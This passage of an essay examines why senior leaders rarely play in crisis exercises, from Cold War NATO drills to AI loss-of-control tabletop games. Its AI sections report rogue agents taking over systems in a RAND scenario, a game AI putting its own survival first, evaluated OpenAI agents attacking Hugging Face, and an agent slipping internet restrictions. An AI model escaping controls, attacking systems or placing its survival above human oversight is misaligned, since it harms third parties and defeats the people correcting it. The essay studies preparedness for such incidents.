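In 1989 or 1990, McFarlane told the journalist Don Oberdorfer that someone, probably in the Pentagon, had warned that holding such an exercise "with principals in place" could alarm the Soviets, who were already anxious. He said he took the matter to Weinberger, who agreed that there should be "some very obvious missing players". According to McFarlane, the president, the vice president, the Joint Chiefs and one of the commanders in the US European Command did not take part.

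The other evidence is mostly against him. Weinberger told Oberdorfer in October 1989 that he remembered nothing of the kind and that McFarlane's memory "exceeds mine in many instances". Gregory Pedlow, the chief historian at NATO's military headquarters, wrote that national leaders had no part in the exercise and that "no such involvement was ever planned". According to the National Security Archive's documents, the Joint Chiefs contributed only a small cell of staff, and similar cells played the political authorities who approved the nuclear strikes. Reagan was in Asia for much of the exercise, on a state visit that his staff must have arranged well beforehand.

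McFarlane also called the nuclear part of Able Archer "very rare" and could not remember another exercise since the 1960s that had gone through the steps to general war. But NATO held Able Archer every year, and WINTEX-CIMEX 83 had gone as far as nuclear release only eight months earlier. If he was wrong about how rare such exercises were, he could easily have been wrong about who was meant to play.

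Two details give McFarlane a little support. First, NATO's supreme commander decided before the exercise to reduce the level of the nuclear exchange. The US Air Force's after-action report does not explain why, but NATO's own summary attributes the reduced nuclear play to a scenario that began at a low level of crisis. Second, the supreme commander's British deputy, Air Chief Marshal Sir Peter Terry, played his part for him. The supreme commander also headed the US European Command, so he may have been the missing commander McFarlane had in mind. But deputies often stand in for busy superiors, so this doesn't show that anyone withdrew the supreme commander.

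Some writers have made the opposite mistake. When it announced a book on the exercise, the National Security Archive (2016) wrote that "the top military and political leaders involved were entirely real". That is hard to reconcile with its own earlier documents, unless it meant the leaders whom the exercise affected.

McFarlane may have talked with Weinberger about keeping the exercise low-key and later remembered this as a decision to withdraw the president. Pedlow was an authority on NATO's plans but may not have known about every suggestion made in Washington. Unless a memorandum from the autumn of 1983 is found that shows otherwise, there is no good reason to say that Reagan was withdrawn from Able Archer, because he was probably never going to play in it.

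A document from a month later shows that the concern was real. On 8 December 1983 General Colin Powell, Weinberger's military assistant, wrote about Night Train 84, an American-Canadian exercise planned for the following April. He warned that although a worldwide nuclear exercise could show strength of purpose, others could see it as "showing an intent for use of nuclear weapons". It might also disturb arms talks or preparations for a summit. The exercise went ahead from 5 to 13 April 1984.

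Weinberger knew from experience how an exercise could worry the other side. He told Oberdorfer that a large North Korean exercise had once alarmed him, even though everyone knew it took place every year, because he kept asking what would happen if it was real and the United States had lost five days.

Keeping leaders out of an exercise may not prevent alarm, however. Blackwell concluded from the record of both sides' exercises that the other side rarely received the message planners meant to send. Reagan was visibly absent from one exercise, on a public visit to Tokyo and Seoul, yet some Soviet air units still went on alert.

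### Time, embarrassment and rehearsed answers

Top leaders rarely have time for a whole exercise. WINTEX-CIMEX 85 ran from 26 February to 13 March 1985, according to Hansard (1984), the record of the British Parliament, and no prime minister could have spent sixteen days on it. Reagan's part in Ivy League 82 was less than two hours and a telephone call. Carlucci had also invited Vice President George Bush to fly in the airborne command post during the simulated SIOP decision, but Bush did not go.

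Leaders who visit an exercise only briefly save time but miss most of what they might learn. CIA critics of the Ivy League exercise thought the volume of incoming reports was one of the president's worst problems, and those reports built up over several days. A leader who arrives for the last half hour, when the choice is made, doesn't see the confusion that came before it.

Leaders may also look foolish. We know that Schweiker, then secretary of health and human services, had difficulty with the SIOP briefing in 1982 because a CIA officer on his team wrote it down. The same remark about a president would have been far more damaging, and more tempting to leak.

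A war game can embarrass even a leader who does not take part. When the papers of a 1983 British game became public thirty years later, The Herald reported that Margaret Thatcher's government had imagined rounding up Scottish nationalists. The players were civil servants from the Ministry of Defence and the Foreign Office, and the threat came from a fictional group called "Free Caledonia". If Thatcher had taken part, she would have had to answer for the idea personally.

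It is harder to find a leader who refused to play for fear of being held to a rehearsed answer. The fear is reasonable, because an ally who had seen a president approve a nuclear strike in an exercise might count on him to approve a real one. But such commitments may be weaker than they look. In the four-nation game that an organiser described to WGBH, the players got round their agreed decisions by arguing about which stage of the crisis they were in. A leader could likewise escape a rehearsed decision by saying that the real crisis was different.

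### British practice

Ministers were routinely absent from British exercises. Every two years, civil servants spent weeks rehearsing the transition from peace to nuclear war, according to NBC News' *How Britain planned to cope with nuke attack*. Intelligence chiefs gave mock briefings each day, and senior civil servants playing the prime minister and cabinet decided how to respond. They dealt with issues ranging from suspected subversives to the evacuation of art treasures from London.

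The best-described example is WINTEX-CIMEX 81. *Winter Exercise*, by the BBC radio producer Tinline, describes a 200-page file of minutes and reports covering a fortnight in March 1981. Richard Hastie-Smith, a senior civil servant, played the prime minister for much of the time. The planners, who had lived through the strikes and unrest of the 1970s, gave the "cabinet" plenty of trouble at home. Extreme nationalists escaped from prison, protesters urged soldiers not to fight, and at one point the authorities banned marches and briefly arrested the leader of the opposition and the Archbishop of Canterbury. After the Soviet Union took a further step towards war, the players finally had to decide whether Britain should use its nuclear weapons.

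This arrangement suited the exercises, which were meant to test plans across the whole government. Hansard (1989) lists sixteen departments that took part in WINTEX 89, including Agriculture, Customs and the Welsh Office. Most of their staff needed to practise their own procedures, which required someone to make the prime minister's decisions on time, and a civil servant could do this well enough.

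Ministers did sometimes hear what had happened in the exercises. A news report quoted in MetaFilter's *when two tribes go to war* (2009) describes a young official who made a Latin pun during one exercise. He later learned that the foreign secretary, Alec Douglas-Home, had asked, "Who is that very foolish young man?" The story is third-hand and suggests only that a minister noticed the jokes.

### What a stand-in costs

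Hastie-Smith told Tinline that it was one thing to write briefs for a prime minister on the brink of nuclear war, but "quite another to have to take the decisions yourself". He had learned something that briefings leave out, but in a real war Thatcher would have had to make the decisions while he went back to writing briefs.

A leader can ask for a report afterwards, as William Casey, the director of central intelligence, did when he requested a briefing on Ivy League 82. But a briefing does not reproduce the experience of playing, especially the pressure of having to choose. Wimmer's appeal to Kohl, if it happened as he said, is the main exception in the record, because it reached Kohl while he could still do something about the exercise.

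The staff also learn to work for someone unlike the real leader. A civil servant playing the prime minister knows the government's plans, probably helped write some of them, and will never have to defend an arrest in Parliament or win an election. A politician might have ignored the plan or argued for hours about the Archbishop. The exercise may therefore have shown that the plans worked for civil servants like those who wrote them.

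The American planners chose more suitable people for Ivy League 82. It was the first exercise sponsored by the Joint Chiefs in which former civilian officials as senior as Rogers and Helms took part. But according to the *Wall Street Journal*, Rogers answered a chemical attack with tactical nuclear weapons, and there is no evidence that Reagan would have done the same. If he had refused, the commanders and diplomats would have faced a different war. Obama's officials later learned how much the choice of players can matter, when a group of deputies and a group of cabinet members played the same game and reached opposite decisions about using a nuclear weapon.

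### The case for keeping leaders out

Some exercise planners had good reason to prefer a stand-in. Weinberger thought the other players in Proud Prophet would behave differently if they knew the secretary of defense was among them. Officers might keep quiet about a flaw in the plan, or guess what he wanted and recommend it. Carter's presence distorted Ivory Item by drawing so many assistants onto the call that he complained.

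A real leader can also ruin an exercise by making a sensible decision. Able Archer was meant to practise the move to nuclear weapons, and the simulated authorities approved each request in time for the next stage. If a real prime minister had refused a request on the second day, headquarters across Europe would have had little left to rehearse. Schelling's senior players were cautious in the Berlin games, and the same caution would have disrupted an exercise like Able Archer.

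The staff would have trouble criticising a leader's decisions after an exercise. The Joint Chiefs promised the players in the Ivy League exercise that nobody would second-guess their main decisions. If Reagan had played, the staff would probably have held back even without that promise.

These reasons for keeping a president out are convincing for a large exercise designed to test communications and procedures, but less so for a small game about decisions. If advisers defer to a president in a game, they will very likely defer to him in a war as well, and he would do better to find that out beforehand. Limiting the number of people on the line also fixed the problem in Ivory Item quite easily. None of the organisers seems to have run the same game with and without the leader, so how much his presence changes the play is still a matter of opinion.

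### Cheney and Rumsfeld

Dick Cheney and Donald Rumsfeld took part in secret exercises at least once a year during the 1980s. Neither was a top leader at the time; Cheney was a congressman and Rumsfeld ran the drug company G. D. Searle. In *The Armageddon Plan*, Mann (2004) reported that each would disappear for three or four days, leaving his wife with only a Washington telephone number for emergencies.

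The exercises tested a programme for keeping the government going after a nuclear attack and, like Nine Lives, relied on dispersing the president's possible successors. Three teams took turns to leave Washington in the middle of the night for a bunker or a disused military base. Each had 40 to 60 officials, a cabinet member ready to become president, and an experienced chief of staff. Cheney and Rumsfeld, who had both been Gerald Ford's chief of staff, led two of the teams. The cabinet members changed from one exercise to the next and included the secretaries of agriculture and commerce. Mann suspected that some would have been figureheads.

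The teams worked on practical questions, such as how an obscure cabinet member could prove that he was now president. He might order an American submarine to surface, since only someone in control of the armed forces could do that. The planners also considered whether to reassemble Congress. One of them told Mann they had decided that "it would be easier to operate without them". Reagan had set up the programme by secret order, without asking Congress to pass a law.

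Cheney and Rumsfeld could play so often partly because the usual objections hardly applied to them. The organisers scheduled most exercises for congressional recesses, so Cheney missed little work. Neither man held an office in which his choices would have revealed American policy, and unlike Rogers, they were practising jobs they would really have done. When Cheney became secretary of defense in 1989, and so part of the National Command Authority, he stopped leading a team.

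By 11 September 2001 Cheney was vice president and Rumsfeld was again secretary of defense. After the attacks that morning, Cheney urged President George W. Bush to stay away from Washington and had the speaker of the House and several cabinet members moved to a secure site. Rumsfeld sent his deputy, Paul Wolfowitz, out of the city. According to Mann, Cheney and Rumsfeld had begun to "act out parts of a script they had rehearsed years before".

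The actions are well supported. Government Executive's *Agencies implemented "armageddon" plan after 9/11 attacks* (2004) cites the television programme *Nightline* as confirming the order to Wolfowitz. The actions also closely resemble the exercises. A few days after the attacks, Cheney mentioned having done "a lot of planning during the Cold War" for a nuclear incident, but he did not mention the drills. According to Thompson's *Profile of James Mann, author of a new book on Reagan*, Mann learned about the drills largely from the memories of participants, the first of whom mentioned them in passing during an interview for a book about Bush's advisers.

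Another, simpler explanation is that Cheney and Rumsfeld were following a plan already in force on 9/11, which they could have done without remembering the 1980s exercises. Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism chief, said in ABC News' *Secret 'Armageddon Plan' in Motion on 9/11* (2004) that "the entire continuity-of-government program was activated" that morning, with every federal agency ordered to staff a headquarters outside Washington. He also said that Bush's flight to Nebraska, which some people criticised, was part of the plan. Mann wrote that the Clinton administration had abandoned the programme as a relic of the Cold War, but Clarke's account suggests that some version survived or that another had replaced it.

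Kenneth Duberstein, another former team leader, recalled in ABC News' *The Armageddon Plan* that he thought "It's working" as the day went on. He was apparently talking about 11 September. Like Cheney and Rumsfeld, he had spent days preparing for something that had never happened, and he may have been quick to recognise it.

The exercises probably taught Cheney and Rumsfeld a procedure, making them faster and more confident in dispersing people, whether or not a written plan told them to. Mann also argued that the programme helps to explain how the administration thought and behaved in the following months. The evidence for this is much thinner, because both men had run the Pentagon and had decades of other experience to draw on. The Christian Science Monitor's *The evolution of America's preemptive-strike policy*, a review of Mann's book, describes him as tracing the administration's policy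 of striking first to the education, careers and relationships of a whole group of advisers over three decades.

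## AI executives and officials in loss-of-control exercises

Researchers have run crisis exercises about artificial intelligence since at least 2018, and governments and AI companies now run them too. As in NATO's exercises, the people who would make the final decisions have mostly not taken part. In a loss-of-control exercise, AI systems act against the intentions of their developers or operators, and the players must respond. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines loss of control as a situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences.

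Many other AI exercises deal with misuse, in which a person uses a working system to do harm. A developer may be able to end a loss-of-control crisis by shutting down its own system, so its chief executive would be one of the main decision-makers. The chief executive can do much less against criminals who have already copied a model.

### Who has played

In June 2024 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held the US government's first tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. More than 50 specialists spent four hours at a Microsoft office in Virginia working out how to share information after an attack involving an AI system. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reported that the agency kept the details of the simulated incident secret. A second exercise tested a draft response plan, according to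 CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*.

The companies seem to have sent mainly security staff. OpenAI's comment in the official announcement came from its head of security, and Microsoft's came from its chief cybersecurity adviser. The chief executives of three specialist security firms also praised the exercise, but CISA did not say that they had taken part. CISA's director, Jen Easterly, gave the opening remarks.

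The RAND Corporation, whose analysts ran nuclear games in the 1950s, runs a series of "Day After" exercises about artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, with more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours a run, that is about 13 players per run. He wrote that the players included policymakers and "industry leaders" but did not name them. RAND's *Infinite Potential* draws together 26 loss-of-control games held between June 2025 and February 2026, including one set of games about European energy. The total has since reached the hundreds, according to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*.

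RAND's European branch used the same format with more senior players, but for a misuse crisis. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for cyberattacks. The state had publicly backed and funded the developer, so acting against it meant admitting a government failure. In the second turn, a rival released an equally capable model that anyone could download, and the players lost the leverage they'd had in the first. They spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis.

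Two games give the players more freedom. Gruetzemacher and Avin (2025) describe Intelligence Rising, a strategic simulation game in which players act for governments and AI developers racing to build transformative AI. *Beyond human control* (2025) describes a Paris session with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely.

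The AI Futures Project, the group behind the forecast *AI 2027*, runs the other. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, described a session in which about a dozen people played such roles as the American president and the AI safety community. Each half-hour round represented a few months of rapid AI progress. Adler played the AI and rolled dice to decide its values, which produced an AI that was not evil but would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity. He called his account *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. But he was not a sceptic before the session, since he already believed that nobody knew how to make AI systems behave as people want.

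The outcome of that game depends heavily on the starting assumptions. A participant in two other sessions saw humans win easily when a cautious, competent American government led an international pause, but the AIs won easily when the organisers made China the cautious, competent power instead.

Officials have also joined smaller events. In spring 2025 Canada's Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister, co-hosted a full-day exercise described in CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes a simulation the institute ran in which players received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company, followed by signs of foreign interference. In January 2025 public safety leaders and federal officials discussed threats to emergency services, according to the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP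 Convenes Tabletop Exercise on AI Threats to Emergency Response* (2025).

The strongest sign that company leaders take part comes from Curi (2026), *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*. She reported that top executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were privately gaming out the public and political reaction to an AI catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, power or water. OpenAI confirmed that "teams" there work through a range of scenarios in preparedness exercises, and Anthropic declined to comment. Curi did not name any participants. The planning she described also concerned the politics after a disaster, when the companies hoped to shape new laws, so an executive could take part without having to decide whether to shut down a model.

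No published account of these exercises names a serving head of government or the serving chief executive of a major AI developer as a player. Some may have played in private, especially inside their own companies.

| Exercise | Most senior players known | Main decisions | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA, two in 2024 | Company security staff and federal officials | How to share information after an attack | A draft response plan |
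| Robot Insurgency, four runs in 2025 | Current or former government principals | Whom to blame, what to shut down | A list of missing capabilities and plans |
| RAND in Europe, three sessions | Senior officials | Whether to act against a state-backed developer | A list of priorities for preparation |
| Intelligence Rising, Paris | Former officials | How to compete with a rival power | No measured effect |
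| AI Futures Project | Specialists in AI and national security | How to pursue each role's goals as AI improves | One player's account of changed thinking |
| AI companies, 2026 | Unnamed top executives | How to respond to a political revolt | Efforts to educate Congress |

### Robot Insurgency from beginning to end

RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) gives an unusually full account of one loss-of-control exercise, Robot Insurgency, covering four runs that began in spring 2025. A facilitator played the national security adviser and convened the Principals Committee, where cabinet-level officials agree what to recommend to the president. Each run took two hours, and the players did not have to prepare.

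Of the fifty participants, seven were current or former government principals, ten were current or former staff, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Everyone in the fourth group was a current or former official, while the third group had no principals, and nine of its twelve members were junior analysts.

In the first turn, an expert told the players that a huge cyberattack on the United States had affected autonomous vehicles, drones, robots and the systems that control water and power. Twenty-six people had died in Los Angeles, and other countries were reporting similar attacks. Nobody knew who was responsible. The players had to consider military options against suspect states and whether to shut down digital systems.

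The players' recommendations depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI agent, a program that acts on its own, had gone rogue, they needed China's help quickly to lock down networks. Because a government could hardly mobilise against China and seek its close cooperation at the same time, the players looked for steps that made sense in every case, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating suspect data centres.

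The second turn was set a week later. Investigators had traced the attack to uncontrolled AI agents that had spread through networks worldwide and were taking over factories. The agents did not communicate, and nobody knew their goals. Players in all four runs wanted to counterattack but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronic equipment. In one run, players pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the communications the government would need to organise a response.

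Two groups argued about what to tell the public. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy machines the agents could control. Others feared people would wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery.

At the end, the facilitator asked the players to reconsider what they had recommended in the first turn. Anyone who had wanted to move against China now knew that China had not ordered the attack. In some runs, the players also discussed what might have prevented the crisis. RAND's analysts then compared notes from the four runs. Players wanted faster ways to study AI models and trace attacks, backups for critical infrastructure, a private channel to China and a response plan written before the crisis.

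This is useful evidence about gaps in preparation, but it does not show whether the players changed their minds, because Smith and colleagues report no comparison of the players' views before and after. The notetakers also recorded needs that were implied but not stated in discussion, so some findings are the analysts' inferences.

The team had written the second turn in advance, so a group could learn that it had blamed China too soon, but not whether a better decision in the first week would have stopped the agents. Because all the participants played members of the Principals Committee, nobody played the head of the company that had built the agents, who was one of the people most likely to know how to stop them.

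### The case for executives and ministers playing themselves

In a real loss-of-control crisis, the first useful order might well come from a company. The players in Robot Insurgency doubted the government could shut down enough systems and noted that most AI expertise was in the private sector. A chief executive can tell staff to stop training a model or withdraw it from customers. OpenAI and Anthropic have both said they halted development over safety concerns and resumed after adding safeguards, according to Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026).

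A chief executive who takes part can also act on what goes wrong. If an exercise shows that nobody on duty at night has the authority to stop a training run, the chief executive could give someone that authority the next morning. Carter's participation in Ivory Item had this sort of result.

A stand-in could find the same problem and write a memo about it, but the decision to stop is harder to delegate. The chief executive would have to make it with incomplete evidence, knowing that a false alarm could cost the company a great deal and that a rival might not stop. A head of security standing in would not be risking the company in the same way and might choose differently from the chief executive, as the deputies did from their bosses in the game that Obama's officials played.

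Ministers have a similar reason to play. In the European exercises, officials had to decide whether to turn against a company their government had supported. A civil servant playing a minister can make that choice on technical grounds, but the real minister would have to defend it to voters and colleagues, perhaps after personally announcing the company's funding.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, may have given another reason. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes him as writing that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes". If people know the arguments but have not absorbed them, having to act in a simulated crisis might affect them more than another briefing would. This is plausible, though the MIT survey offers little support for it.

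### The case against

Executives have legal and commercial reasons to stay away from these exercises. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had filed confidentially to go public and might list as early as mid-October at a value approaching $2 trillion. OpenAI was preparing its own offering, reportedly at more than $1 trillion. An investor or an injured customer could try to use notes from an exercise in court, particularly if the notes showed that the chief executive knew of a danger and did nothing.

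The companies have admitted the danger in general terms. According to *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* in Tom's Hardware, Anthropic's prospectus lists "existential risks to humanity" among its main risk factors. A general warning like this protects a company, but a record showing, for example, that its staff took six hours to stop a simulated runaway model could be used against it. Lawyers might therefore advise the chief executive not to play, or the organisers not to take notes. Without notes, the executive could still learn something from the exercise, but nobody else could check it.

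Leaks are a related problem. Curi learned about the companies' private planning even though Anthropic refused to discuss it, much as the *Wall Street Journal* had learned about Ivy League 82. If a rival learned how much evidence a chief executive would want before pausing, it could plan around that decision. An attacker might care more about which systems staff could not shut down.

Sceptical executives can also object that the designers have a message to promote. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that they "chose to lean into the risk of the loss of control" when writing Robot Insurgency. Their funders included Jaan Tallinn and Open Philanthropy, both long-time supporters of work on AI risk, though RAND says donors have no influence on its findings. The choice was reasonable for finding gaps in a response plan, but players cannot learn from the exercise how likely a rogue AI is, because the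 scenario includes one by design.

A company can build its own message into an exercise. Executives who rehearse the politics of a catastrophe may conclude that their main problem is an ill-informed Congress. Curi reports that the planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, and that the planners expect legislators to find it hard to shut AI down. That forecast may be correct, but it also serves the interests of companies that do not want to be shut down.

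Many of these leaders already have firm views. Axios reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Someone like him does not need an exercise to persuade him that the danger is real. An executive who considers such fears exaggerated could dismiss the same scenario as propaganda. In either case, a chief executive would probably learn more about how the company would respond than about the danger.

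Even an executive who changed their mind might not be able to do much alone. Axios describes leaders who see a race they cannot safely slow by themselves and want governments or rivals to impose restraint on everyone. A chief executive could still pause a dangerous model, but a long pause would be easier to sustain if competitors and officials had agreed to it. That is a reason to put several companies and a government in the same exercise, although having more participants would also increase the risk of leaks.

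An executive might refuse to take part because of the risks of exposure and leaks, and organisers can reduce both by keeping the group small and restricting access to the notes. The designers' influence is harder to remove, but it matters less when the aim is to test whether a company can carry out an order than when it is to change what the chief executive believes about AI.

### What an exercise could add to a real incident

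In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, reported the following month that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, the attack took place on 11–13 July, and OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. In Robot Insurgency, written more than a year earlier, a week also passed before the government knew that AI agents were behind the attack.

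OpenAI later paused the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that was preparing its latest models for release for two weeks, according to *Path to Astra* (September 2026). No Cold War exercise is known to have stopped a weapons programme, even briefly. The pause does not prove that the attack changed the leaders' beliefs, because they also had to reassure customers, regulators and the company their agents had attacked. But it shows that a real failure can give a company reasons to act that a simulated one cannot.

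A real event can also persuade people who were unmoved by argument. In *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum recalled finding a well-known argument about AI catastrophe "intellectually convincing" in 2022, though it did not feel real until after the Hugging Face attack. This is the account of one self-selected person who does not run a company. Still, it describes the change that people who favour exercises hope to produce, brought about by news of an actual attack.

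Experience did not prevent another failure on 20 September, when an OpenAI research agent got round restrictions on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot after training had resumed. Freedom Bunker's *Planning For Pitchforks* (2026), an article on a news aggregation site, summarises the company's disclosures. By 25 September OpenAI had paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models while it checked its fixes. The new controls may have blocked the route the agents took in July but left another open.

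An exercise could therefore be useful even to executives who have lived through an incident, because the organisers could vary the failure so that staff do not prepare only for a repeat of that incident. In one version, the agents might be confined to the company's own computers. In another, they might have copied themselves to a data centre abroad, where the chief executive could not simply order a shutdown.

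Exercises could also include people who had no part in the response to the Hugging Face attack. A power company or a finance ministry might have to act within hours of learning that an AI developer had lost control of its agents, and the attack gave them little practice at this. A simulated crisis can also test decisions that should be tested before a disaster, such as whether a chief executive would shut down a service that hospitals depended on.

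Executives have already seen agents escape and ordered pauses, which might attract senior players to exercises held in 2026 but would also make the effects of those exercises harder to evaluate. If an executive plays in December and calls for stricter controls in January, it will be difficult to say whether the game, the July attack or pressure from Washington was the reason. Historians have the same problem in judging what influenced Reagan in November 1983.

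### Choices for the organisers

People still argue about how Ivy League 82 affected Reagan's views, partly because nobody questioned him about them shortly before and after the exercise. Organisers of an AI exercise could ask each leader for written answers before and after it. Specific questions would work best, such as what evidence would make them stop a training run, how long their staff would need to stop it, and what they would have to see before restarting it. Most of these leaders have already said publicly whether they think AI is dangerous, and if asked that again they would probably repeat their answers.

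Five or six chief executives are too few for a statistical test to mean much, but writing down and dating their answers would at least leave a record of what they said at the time. A few executives who only read the scenario could serve as a rough comparison.

Companies that run commercial exercises give similar advice. In *How to get your tabletop exercise started*, Hurley reports that organisers should decide in advance what would count as success and set different objectives for executives and technical teams. Brian Donohue, a security researcher, told him that without a clear plan, people end up "playing infosec Dungeons and Dragons" with no measurable result. For a loss-of-control exercise, one measure could be the time between the first warning and a confirmed shutdown.

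The staff who would carry out the decisions should also take part. Presidents signed directives asking for limited attacks, but officers in Omaha planned large ones. A chief executive's order to "pause the model" could go wrong similarly, because engineers would have to decide whether it covered copies used in research, customers' systems or agents already working on a long task. CISA's first exercise included specialists but, as far as its announcement shows, not the chief executives of the largest developers, and the executives in Curi's account may have played without engineers.

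The engineers could work in a separate room, because bringing everyone onto one call would repeat the crowding that annoyed Carter in Ivory Item. They could receive the order in the chief executive's own words and try to carry it out on a test system. Afterwards the two groups could compare what the executive had meant with what the engineers had done.

The Soviet General Staff's suppressed findings show that unwelcome results need to be protected from the people they embarrass. An AI company about to sell shares might be tempted to suppress a report that its safeguards had failed. Keeping a sealed copy with an outside auditor or a government agency would make that harder, but it would also increase the legal exposure that keeps executives away. Governments may therefore have to offer some protection for honest records if they want chief executives to take part.

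Organisers could keep a leader's choices confidential for some years while promptly telling the staff what had failed. Destroying the record, as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs ordered for Ivory Item, would be the wrong solution.

Finally, someone must check that the options in the scenario exist, because some options in Reagan's 1982 briefing apparently did not. Players in Robot Insurgency asked for shutdowns they doubted anyone could carry out. Curi mentions a bipartisan proposal to require a "kill switch" on advanced AI, and says experts have questioned whether turning off all AI systems is viable. Tom's Hardware mentions cases in which such a switch failed to stop a rogue agent.

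Smith and colleagues plan to give some later players capabilities that the first groups lacked, such as a quick way to trace the attack, and see whether they help. Before giving a chief executive similar options, the organisers should have engineers test and time each one on real equipment, because an executive who practises with an unrealistic ten-minute shutdown may leave more confident and less prepared. If stopping every copy of a model takes three hours, it should take three hours in the exercise, and the agents should be free to act in the meantime.
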